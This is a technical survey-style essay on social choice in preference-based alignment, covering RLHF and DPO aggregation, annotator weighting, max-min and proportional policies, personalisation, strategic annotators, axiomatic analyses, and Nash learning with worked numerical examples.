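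The usual penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. A small β concentrates the policy on the answer with the highest score, while a large β preserves any imbalance in the reference policy. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B, the model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, although the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible. They also prove that replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with others from the same family does not remove the bias.

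Their alternative is preference matching, in which the policy gives each answer the probability with which the fitted Plackett-Luce model predicts that people would choose it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')}}$$

To find a penalty that leads to this policy, they add an unknown term $R(\pi)$ to the reward and require that the matching policy be the best one. At the maximum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must have the same value for every answer. Under the matching policy, $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant, so

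$$\big(\pi R(\pi)\big)' = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

The solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the result. Its average is the entropy with a weight of exactly 1, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 with a reference policy that gives every text the same probability.

Pure matching failed in practice because it treats all texts equally. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to its own text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity was 2,344 with pure matching and about 7 with standard RLHF. They therefore brought the reference policy back as a filter. The entropy term applies to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual penalty applies to the rest. This separates the anchor's two roles better than a single β does, since the reference policy mainly determines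 which texts count as plausible and has less influence on the choice among them. The threshold still matters, because a reasonable answer can fall below it if the starting model almost never gives that answer.

With Llama 2 7B and a β of 1, the filtered method reduced the average divergence between the policy's choices and the reward model's predictions from 2.23 to 1.57. The answers became more than twice as long, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The test measured agreement with the reward model, which is the method's target, and did not measure whether people's real preferences were better represented.

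The two are quite different for the hundred annotators. A policy that matches the fitted scores gives Hedged 55%, Direct 33% and Refusal 12%. A policy could instead match the annotators' first choices, which are Direct for 55 people, Hedged for 45 and Refusal for nobody. The table shows what a random member of the group would get from each policy.

| Policy | Chance of their favourite | Chance of their least favourite |
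|---|---|---|
| Always Direct | 55% | 45% |
| Always Hedged | 45% | 0% |
| Match the fitted scores | 43% | 21% |
| Match the first choices | 50.5% | 25% |

Matching the fitted scores does worse on both counts than always giving the Hedged answer, because a random draw doesn't send each answer to the people who want it. It often gives Direct to someone who hates it and Hedged to someone who finds it a nuisance. Matching would also reproduce any careless errors in the votes. Xiao and colleagues limit their proposal to prompts with no single correct answer, which excludes the worst cases of this kind.

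The argument for spread is stronger when variety has value in itself. Someone who asks for ten story ideas does not want the most popular idea ten times. On a contested political question, a chatbot that gives millions of people the same view could shift public opinion, even if a majority already held that view. A company that uses a model to estimate demand needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, as in Xiao and colleagues' case of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A developer with such aims also has to check the spread directly because, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out, maximising reward can hide a collapse. In the example, the policy that always hedges has the highest average reward.

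Preserving what people prefer is also different from preserving how people answer. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) considers a reference policy that already reproduces the full range of human responses. Preference training makes some of those responses rarer unless the reward is the same for all of them, in which case the preferences contain no information. If the reference policy doesn't match people, preferences could in principle correct it, but the paper found little sign that they do. Its estimates of which response was more typical of people agreed only weakly with annotators' preferences, and when the responses were of similar length, agreement was at or below chance.

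Some methods preserve the disagreement without choosing an answer at random. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show several answers side by side, write a statement that different groups can accept, or select the policy that best fits a user's stated preference. They also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. That is a serious concern for political questions, but a much smaller one for how frankly a chatbot explains a side effect, where a setting that users control would give all hundred annotators their favourite answer. No single policy in the table can do that.

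## How should conflicting annotators be weighed?

A frankness setting helps only if different users can get different answers. When one model has to serve everyone, the developer must decide how much each annotator's comparisons count. Most training code weights all comparisons equally, so annotators who supply more labels have more influence.

### Counting labels, people or populations

Suppose a developer collects comparisons of Direct and Hedged only. Each of the 55 annotators who prefer Direct judges 20 such pairs, while each of the 45 who prefer Hedged judges 30, perhaps because they work longer shifts. The dataset then contains 1,100 votes for Direct and 1,350 for Hedged, so Hedged wins even though most annotators prefer Direct.

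The developer can correct this by giving annotator $i$, who made the set of comparisons $C_i$, a weight $w_i$ in the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\, C_i} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Giving every annotator a weight of 1 makes each label count equally. Giving an annotator who made $n_i$ comparisons a weight of $1/n_i$ makes each person count equally, and Direct wins by 55 to 45. A third option is to match the population by giving each member of a group a weight of $q/(m\,n_i)$, where $q$ is the group's share of the population and $m$ is the number of annotators from that group. Suppose the 55 annotators who prefer Direct are all under 40, the 45 who prefer Hedged are all older, and older people make up 60% of users. Hedged then wins by 60 to 40.

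Counting labels makes sense if each label measures something that everyone agrees on, such as whether a summary is accurate, because more measurements provide more evidence. It is hard to defend if labels express what people want, since labeling more examples doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to a chatbot they like.

Weighting annotators to match the population also makes the result less precise. If 90 of 100 annotators come from a group that is only half the population, the other 10 must each count nine times as much. Survey statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is each annotator's weight. Here it is 36, so the 100 annotators provide about as much information as 36 from a balanced sample would.

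### What majority labels do

Many developers settle disagreements between annotators before training. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical preference datasets reduce annotators' votes on each pair to one majority label, and that several prominent projects have trained only on such labels.

This changes the voting rule. With each vote share replaced by 1, 0 or (for a tied vote) ½, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat:

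$$C(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\Big(\text{rivals that } a \text{ beats} + \tfrac12\,\text{rivals that } a \text{ ties with}\Big)$$

Training on majority verdicts follows the Copeland rule, which always selects a majority winner if there is one, as *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) explains. Among the hundred annotators, Direct scores 1, Hedged ½ and Refusal 0, so this training puts Direct first instead of Hedged.

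*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that the Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority. All hundred annotators prefer Hedged to Refusal and only 55 prefer Direct to Hedged, but the rule counts both majorities equally. Hedged won under the Borda rule because its majority over Refusal was unanimous.

The change of winner also requires a large panel for each pair. Suppose a reward model learns from many similar prompts, and three random members of the hundred judge each pair. Direct wins 57% of panel votes against Hedged and 57% against Refusal, while Hedged always beats Refusal. As with single annotators, the model must fit the overall percentages, so Hedged still gets the highest score. Direct comes first only if it wins more than two thirds of the panels, which takes at least 19 annotators per pair. The human datasets that Halpern and colleagues used average between 3.5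 and 7.6 annotators per pair. A developer who thinks the model follows the majority may therefore still get the Borda winner.

Some methods weight annotators by their estimated reliability, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as a standard variation on majority voting. This works well for factual labels, but it can penalize people with unusual tastes. If a method measures reliability by agreement with the majority, the 55 count as right on all three pairs and the 45 on only one. The usual weight for an annotator with accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is −0.69 for the 45, so their votes would count against the answers they prefer.

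The alternative is to keep the vote shares as "soft labels". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this, counting each tie as half a vote for each side. With the Bradley-Terry loss, training on shares is the same as training on all the votes with every pair weighted equally, so the result is again the Borda ranking. A single score per answer still can't represent the disagreement that soft labels preserve in the data.

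### How much do annotators disagree, and about what?

Majority voting is a good way to remove errors. If each annotator judges a factual question correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. But much of the disagreement in preference data doesn't seem to come from errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came not from simple noise but from factors such as the style of the response or vague prompts, which people read in different ways.

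Halpern and colleagues report that the majority on an average pair was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. Small panels inflate these figures, since four people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 69%. MultiPref's average is below that, perhaps because its annotators could also report ties.

Differences between people are clearer when they can describe what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions for an ideal AI system that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views.

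A person who doesn't mention a value may still be happy with it, so these low percentages don't in themselves show a conflict. The clearer conflicts were over human-like behavior and strict safety limits, which some people asked for and others rejected. Some people also distinguished between what the AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which comparisons of two answers can't record. The study is limited because all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, their answers averaged 40 words, and two researchers who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49).

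Demographic groups capture only part of such differences. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, which is a problem for any method that starts by dividing annotators into groups.

### What would it take to learn the average benefit?

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) assumes that people belong to types with different rewards and that a single model should maximise the average reward over people. In one example, 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers and the other 10% find that answer offensive.

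| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward for the 10% | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so the 90% pick the second, offensive answer 62% of the time and the 10% almost never do. That answer wins 56% of the votes overall, so DPO favours it. With an even reference policy and a β of 0.1, the trained model gives it 92% of the time. Stronger objections from the 10% would barely change this result, because they already vote against the answer almost every time.

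Shirali and colleagues also defend the average as a target. Adding a constant, such as 5, to all of one annotator type's rewards would not change that type's choices. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards rank the answers the same way whatever constants are added. They think weighting people unequally would need a strong justification, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

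Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal this average, as earlier examples showed, but knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps. If $\bar d$ is the average gap in reward between two answers and $V$ is its variance across people, the share of votes for the first answer is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. To estimate $V$, the developer needs pairs of comparisons made by the same person. A person's other choices help to predict their vote when a 50–50 split comes from two groups that firmly disagree, but not when everyone is choosing at random. In the example of the offensive answer, $V$ is about 11, which is large enough for an answer with a lower average reward to win 56% of the votes. In a simulation with 40 possible answers, correcting for $V$ moved DPO's policy towards the best answer.

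If every type judges every pair, a loss can be *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data it finds the policy with the highest average reward (after the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy). Shirali and colleagues' loss achieves this by using only the pairs on which all types agree. If $d_u$ is the gap for type $u$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } a)}{P(\text{all choose } b)}=\prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}$$

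so the unanimous verdicts reveal the sum of the gaps.

Another of their examples shows how much data a unanimity requirement can discard. Three equally common types of annotator compare a long summary with a medium-length one. The first type gets 3 more reward from the long summary, while the other two each get 1 more from the medium one. The long summary has the higher average reward, but the medium one wins 50.3% of individual votes. The long summary wins 73% of unanimous verdicts, but the three types agree only 9% of the time, so the developer has to throw away 91% of the data.

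Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly on people's votes must discard the comparisons on which types disagree. A developer therefore has to give up consistency, efficient use of data, or direct training. Without direct training, the developer can train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data with the average and then run DPO. This uses every comparison but requires training and storing several models.

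The unanimity method also relies on people choosing inconsistently. The two camps among the hundred annotators never agree about Direct and Hedged, so the method would have no data on that pair.

The researchers tested the loss on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Compared with training on anonymous labels, the loss raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so the test doesn't show what would be lost by discarding real people's disagreements.

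Oko and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary RLHF. They find that it can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's output, and that the shortfall is moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. Their result concerns the average over all users, which can be high even when one group does badly.

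### Protecting the worst-off group

The other methods differ in how they treat such a group. The table shows each person's expected benefit in the earlier case where the 55 need information that the warnings hide, and the 45 hardly care which answer they get.

| Policy | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Direct | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Always Hedged | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
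| Best for the worst-off group (10% Direct, 90% Hedged) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| In proportion to first choices (55% Direct, 45% Hedged) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Each person's favourite | 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a mixture of reward models, one for each group, and then train the policy to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. They tested this with GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and report that it works when preferences are diverse. The method would have protected the 10% in Shirali and colleagues' example.

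In the table, however, protecting the worst-off group means that each of the 55 loses 0.72 in benefit compared with always giving Direct, while each of the 45 gains only 0.18. Group size makes no difference, so the method would choose the same policy if the second group had 1 member instead of 45. Someone who thinks the worst-off always come first will accept this, but most people would probably want group size to matter.

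A second difficulty is Shirali and colleagues' point about constants. Adding 0.5 to both of the 45's benefits changes none of their choices, but it moves the best policy for the worst-off group from 10% Direct to 60%. Comparisons can't show which set of benefits is correct. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over a common starting point, such as the reference policy, but would then have to defend that starting point as fair.

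A simpler approach is to protect the group with the highest training loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns that doing only this can harm average performance, and offers a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons and $\mu_g$ is the group's weight. A χ of 0 gives the weighted average of the losses, and a χ of 1 gives the highest group loss. But a group can have a high loss without being badly served by the model. If its members choose at random, its loss is at least 0.69 whatever the model does, so training can focus entirely on that group and neglect another with a clear, unmet preference.

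*MPO* (2025) raises the further objection that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats max-min as a special case of a broader approach, which maximises welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. In the table's example, if the developer requires that each of the 45 get at least 0.2, the best policy gives Direct half the time, and the average benefit is 0.42 instead of 0.28. Somebody has to set the limit, but it is a number that other people can see and criticise.

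### Giving each group its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size, without needing to know who belongs to it. Pairwise comparisons alone can limit how large each group could be. Everyone whose favourite is Direct must prefer it to each other answer, so their share can't exceed Direct's smallest share of the vote against any other answer, which is 55%. The same reasoning gives at most 45% for Hedged and 0% for Refusal. These limits add up to 100%, so the shares must be 55%, 45% and 0%. But in the earlier example of a political dispute, every pair of answers splits evenly, so each limit is 50% and we can't tell from the data whether anyone ranks the balanced answer first.

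A proportional policy never drops a minority's favourite, but each user gets a random draw. In the table, the 45 do worse under it than under a policy that always hedges. The proportional policy also gives influence to preferences that a developer may not want to serve. If 2% of annotators like insulting answers, 2% of answers will be insulting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* includes an adjustable setting that moves the policy from proportional shares towards the majority winner, so a developer who uses the method has to choose where to set it.

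Halpern and colleagues represent the disagreement with several reward models. They call a set of models *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the hundred annotators, two models with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are enough. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but they prove that on the order of 1/ε models can achieve an average squared error of ε.

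Their practical method trains one model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and so on. They built sets of up to eight Llama 3 models on four datasets. Sets of two to four already had a lower error than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice, and the gains levelled off at about six. That single-model baseline is fairly easy to beat. On a 55–45 split, a model that treats the majority's choice as certain has a squared error of 0.2, while one ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict 55% and have no error. The set's advantage is that each member represents a consistent view, from which a developer can train a separate policy.

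As with the fitted groups described earlier, a member of the set need not represent any real group. Low error doesn't guarantee that small groups are represented. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme models, those that disagree with the population far more than necessary, without losing much calibration. If 5% of people consistently disagree with the other 95%, removing their model produces a squared error of only 0.0025. Developers can't tell from the votes whether the 5% are extremists or speakers of a minority language whose needs differ from everyone else's.

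### Different answers for different people

Personalisation does best in the table because it doesn't force the two groups to share an answer. It is also more practical than it used to be, since many chatbots now store users' settings and past conversations. The method that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings personalises answers for overlapping groups, such as parents and people under 30. After enough comparisons, no single mixture would beat the personalised policy by much among the members of any named group. Under the usual assumptions about how people choose, each group then gets the best worst-case welfare guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. If nearly all the members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group gets almost all the welfare available.

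In a second study, Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. For the group that did worst under their policy, the best single mixture for that group gave on average 1.07 times as much welfare as the policy did. The ratio was 1.36 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture, and 1.74 for an even mixture of the six answers. Because the people were simulated, the figures mainly show that the method works when groups do have different tastes.

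The guarantee covers only groups that someone names before training. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data. Precision for each group depends on the number of comparisons from its members, so a group with 1% of users needs a random sample about 50 times as large as a group with half of them to reach the same precision. The chatbot also needs each user's group memberships, which may require information the user would rather keep private.

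Clustering people by their choices avoids naming groups in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated decision problems rather than for language models. They want clusters that predict their members' choices well and differ clearly from one another. These aims conflict because more clusters usually improve prediction but make the differences between clusters smaller. Their method assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and disagree mainly about how important it is. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's findings about truthfulness suggest that this assumption would often fail for chatbots.

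Personalisation is harder to defend when an answer affects someone other than the user. If a user wants help writing a cruel message to a former partner, giving the user their favourite answer harms the partner, whose preferences aren't in any profile. Decisions such as who receives a donated kidney can't be personalised at all, because the patients share one outcome. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal to let people adapt a model only within limits that a community sets. This keeps most of the benefit of personalisation for matters such as frankness and tone, but people who disagree about the limits still need a common decision.

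### Annotators who try to steer the result

Annotators can gain influence under any weighting scheme. If every label counts equally, they can submit more labels. If every person counts equally, they can open several accounts. If annotators are weighted to match a population, they can claim to belong to an under-represented group.

When a policy protects the worst-off group, a group can gain by exaggerating how badly off it is. In the earlier case where the warnings are only a small nuisance, the 55 get 1 from Direct and 0.9 from Hedged, and the 45 get 0 and 1. The max-min policy gives Direct 9% of the time, and everyone's expected benefit is 0.91. If the 55 pretend that Hedged is worthless to them, the policy gives Direct half the time. Each of the 55 then gains 0.04, and each of the 45 loses 0.41.

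*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that annotators can manipulate two methods for diverse preferences, MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single dishonest annotator can make the result arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The annotator gains a large influence on the trained policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

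Some rules remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses two of them, assuming that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. One rule holds a separate vote on each pair of answers and ignores how strongly people feel, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. The other picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Annotators have no reason to lie under this rule because their stated preferences matter only if they are picked, and are then followed. For the hundred annotators, the random rule gives the same result as the proportional policy and has the same drawbacks.

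Developers could also search during training for lies that would benefit the annotators who tell them, and add a penalty to the loss for any they find. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews auctions trained this way. A weak search can miss some of these lies, so an auction may look safe until somebody tries a better strategy. The paper lists incentive guarantees and strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

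## Can axioms pick out the right loss?

Resistance to lying is one of many conditions that people might want a voting rule to meet. Voting theorists call these conditions axioms, and they prove which rules always meet them rather than judging a rule by its result in one case. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, recommend this method for preference learning. They argue that maximum likelihood makes sense when annotators are making noisy guesses about a shared truth. When annotators have different values, it may be better to ask whether the procedure treats their preferences reasonably.

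Two axioms matter most in their work. *Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, requires the collective ranking to place one answer above another if every annotator prefers it. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the collective ranking matches it.

The three answers can be ranked in six ways. All hundred annotators prefer Hedged to Refusal, so unanimity rules out three of these rankings, leaving one with Direct on top and two with Hedged on top. Majority consistency then selects the ranking Direct, Hedged, Refusal. But Maskin's weaker independence condition, combined with several standard requirements, leads to the Borda rule, which puts Hedged first. Both sets of axioms sound reasonable in the abstract, but no rule can satisfy both.

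A proof from axioms can show that a rule follows from certain conditions, or that it breaks a condition nobody would want to give up, but not that the conditions are the right ones. A developer also can't adopt every attractive condition, because some of them conflict. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any rule for combining rankings that satisfies both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives must always follow one person.

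### When a model overrules everyone

If each answer's score can take any value, the Bradley-Terry loss satisfies unanimity, because it ranks answers by Borda score and an answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. This argument doesn't carry over to a real reward model, which computes scores from features of the text, so that changing one answer's score changes others. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

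They prove that such a model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen with any strictly convex loss, and with any convex loss that never falls as the model's error grows. (A loss is convex if its curve never bends downwards.) These include the Bradley-Terry loss and most of its common relatives. In the proof, every annotator ranks all the answers, and each annotator's ranking is linear in the same features the model uses, so the failure can't be explained by a shortage of data or by preferences too complicated for the model.

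A small example, adapted from their proof, shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model's only inputs are an answer's length in paragraphs and the quality of its sources, from 0 to 1. Of 100 annotators, 70 value each paragraph at 1 and good sources at 1. The other 30 want brevity, so they value each paragraph at −1 and good sources at 0.5.

| Answer | Paragraphs | Sources | Value to each of the 70 | Value to each of the 30 |
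|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | −3.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The 70 rank A over B over C and the 30 rank them in reverse, so every pair splits 70–30. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives A a lead of 0.58 over B, and B the same lead over C. A is one paragraph longer than B and otherwise the same, so a paragraph must have a weight of 0.58. B is two paragraphs longer than C, which alone would give it a lead of 1.15. To bring that lead down to 0.58, the model has to give good sources a weight of −0.58.

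The model has learned to penalise sources, although all hundred annotators like them. It will therefore score a one-paragraph answer with good sources below C. This happens because votes don't record how strong a preference is. The 70 annotators gain three times as much from getting B instead of C as from getting A instead of B, but the votes split the same way in both comparisons.

Nobody in this example compared the new answer with C, and a vote between them would correct the model. But a vote isn't enough if the new answer's sources are only slightly better than C's, at 0.02 instead of 0. When the annotators compare all four answers, the weight on sources rises only to about −0.09, so the model still ranks C above the new answer, which everyone prefers. Because the two answers are nearly identical, comparing them has little influence on the weights, and the other five comparisons outweigh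 it.

Ge and colleagues show that training on majority verdicts restores majority consistency whenever a linear model can represent the majority's ranking. But they prove that, with linear models, every rule that uses only the winner of each vote breaks unanimity in some cases. If no linear model can match all the majority verdicts, the rule has to overturn at least one, and without the vote margins it may overturn a unanimous verdict instead of a narrow one.

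Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the answer that beats the most rivals, then fills each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also puts an answer first if most annotators rank it first, and it never demotes a winner because an annotator ranks it higher. Applying the rule requires solving a series of small linear programs.

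Even this rule lacks separability, the property that if two groups of annotators separately produce the same ranking, pooling the groups produces that ranking too. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the votes, keeps separability in the linear setting but loses unanimity. When Ge and colleagues require it to satisfy unanimity, it loses separability.

### Can richer models or better data restore unanimity?

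Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that making the model more flexible doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers on which the best-fitting model overrules a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the weights have a suitable limit. The construction needs more answers as the model becomes more flexible, and a polynomial of degree two takes eight. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

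Their explanation is that disagreement among annotators limits how large the weights can grow. When annotators split on a pair, the loss penalises a large gap between the two answers' scores in either direction. Within that limit, frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on the weights, so a unanimous vote on two similar answers may have almost no effect.

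This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and all the differences have the same length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling. They may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to cover all directions equally, and somebody first has to decide which features define a direction.

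*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the data as given and adds a correction to each answer's linear score. The method looks for the smallest total correction that makes the scores satisfy both axioms, and it always finds one. But the corrections belong to particular answers, so they can't be applied to answers the model hasn't seen. A second version therefore also reduces axiom violations in the linear part, which developers can use on new answers. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model, so most of the violations remained.

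### Nash learning and majority cycles

Other researchers have changed the training goal. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward model's single score and works directly with the share of people $p(a,b)$ who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. It looks for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\sum_{a,\,b}\pi(a)\,\pi'(b)\,p(a,b)$$

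The sum is the chance that a random person prefers the first policy's answer to the second's. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that the solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in a majority comparison. Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn studied this voting rule decades ago.

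If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. The interesting case is a majority cycle, like this one from Maura-Rivero and colleagues:

| Preference | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

In a group of three people, red beats blue by two votes to one, and blue beats green and green beats red by the same margin. If a policy always answers "red", an opponent can answer "green" and please two of the three people. The only policy that can't be beaten gives each colour a third of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss gives all three colours the same score, so chance can decide which one a model favours when it is trained without a penalty. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small Gemma 2 model on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this group, ordinary RLHF settled on green every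 time, while a method related to Nash learning gave each colour about a third of the time.

They favour maximal lotteries partly because this is provably the only rule for choosing probabilities that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions. The rule also copes well with near-duplicate answers, and it has the best worst-case welfare guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. But it doesn't share influence between a majority and a minority. Among the hundred annotators, Direct beats both other answers by 55 to 45, so a pure maximal lottery gives Direct every time. It mixes answers only when majorities conflict or tie.

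### What happens when one more person votes?

Holliday and colleagues treat both DPO and Nash learning as voting rules of an unusual kind. An ordinary voting rule takes in only votes. These rules also take in the reference policy's probabilities, and they return new probabilities instead of a winner. In Nash learning the pull towards the reference has a strength τ, which works like β but on a different scale. The researchers test three axioms:

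- Monotonicity: if an annotator moves an answer up in their ranking, its probability should not fall.
- Involvement: if a new annotator ranks an answer first, its probability should not fall, and if a new annotator ranks it last, its probability should not rise.
- Commutativity: training on one group's votes and then on another's should give the same result in either order.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Involvement | Commutativity |
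|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash learning | Only if τ is large enough | No | No |
| Proportional Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Proportional Borda works like the earlier formula for IPO, but uses each answer's total Borda points instead of its average score. A modified IPO loss trains a model towards it.

In a majority cycle, Nash learning can make an answer less likely when it gains support. Without a reference policy, the probability of each colour in a three-colour cycle is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 60 to 40, each colour has a probability of one third. Suppose some people now move red above blue, so that red wins that vote by 70 to 30. The margin between red and blue rises from 20 points to 40, so green's probability rises to a half, while red's and blue's fall to a quarter each.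 Red's probability falls because its gain weakens blue, the only colour that beats green, and green beats red.

A strong pull towards the reference policy prevents this. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning always satisfies monotonicity if τ is at least 1/8 and annotators give complete rankings, with or without ties. If annotators can leave out comparisons, τ must be at least 3/8. The results reported from the original Nash learning experiments are for a τ of 0.008, far below either minimum.

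DPO's problem with involvement is less intuitive, since DPO inherits its scores from a loss that follows the Borda rule. Suppose three annotators rank A over C over B, C over A over B, and C over B over A. The fitted strengths are about 3.14 for A, 1 for B and 9.9 for C. If a fourth annotator ranks A over B over C, the strengths become 3, 1 and 3. A's lead over B shrinks even though the new annotator prefers A to B. The new annotator also gave B its first win over C, which had been by far the strongest answer, and this helped B proportionally more than it helped A.

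Whether this affects behaviour depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives C and favours B over A by 75,000 to 1. At a β of 0.1, A's probability falls from 56% to 44% because somebody ranked it first. If the reference policy gave C reasonably often, A's large gain on C would outweigh its small loss to B.

Much larger effects occur with real votes. Holliday and colleagues used CoVal, the OpenAI dataset described earlier. For one prompt, with Mistral NeMo as the reference policy and a β of 0.1, adding an annotator who ranked an answer first cut that answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. In another case, with a Qwen2.5 model, adding an annotator who ranked an answer last raised its probability from 0.07 to more than 0.99.

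How often such cases occur depends on how one counts them. Holliday and colleagues count a violation only if the probability moves the wrong way by at least 0.01. Their main figures for monotonicity and involvement also leave out every set of rankings in which no single annotator can change a probability by that much.

| Violation | Share of cases that one annotator can shift | Share of all cases |
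|---|---|---|
| DPO, involvement, β = 0.1 | 14–20% | 1.2–1.7% |
| Nash learning, monotonicity, τ = 0.01 | 3–7% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Nash learning, involvement, τ = 0.01 | 4–10% | 0.4–1.1% |

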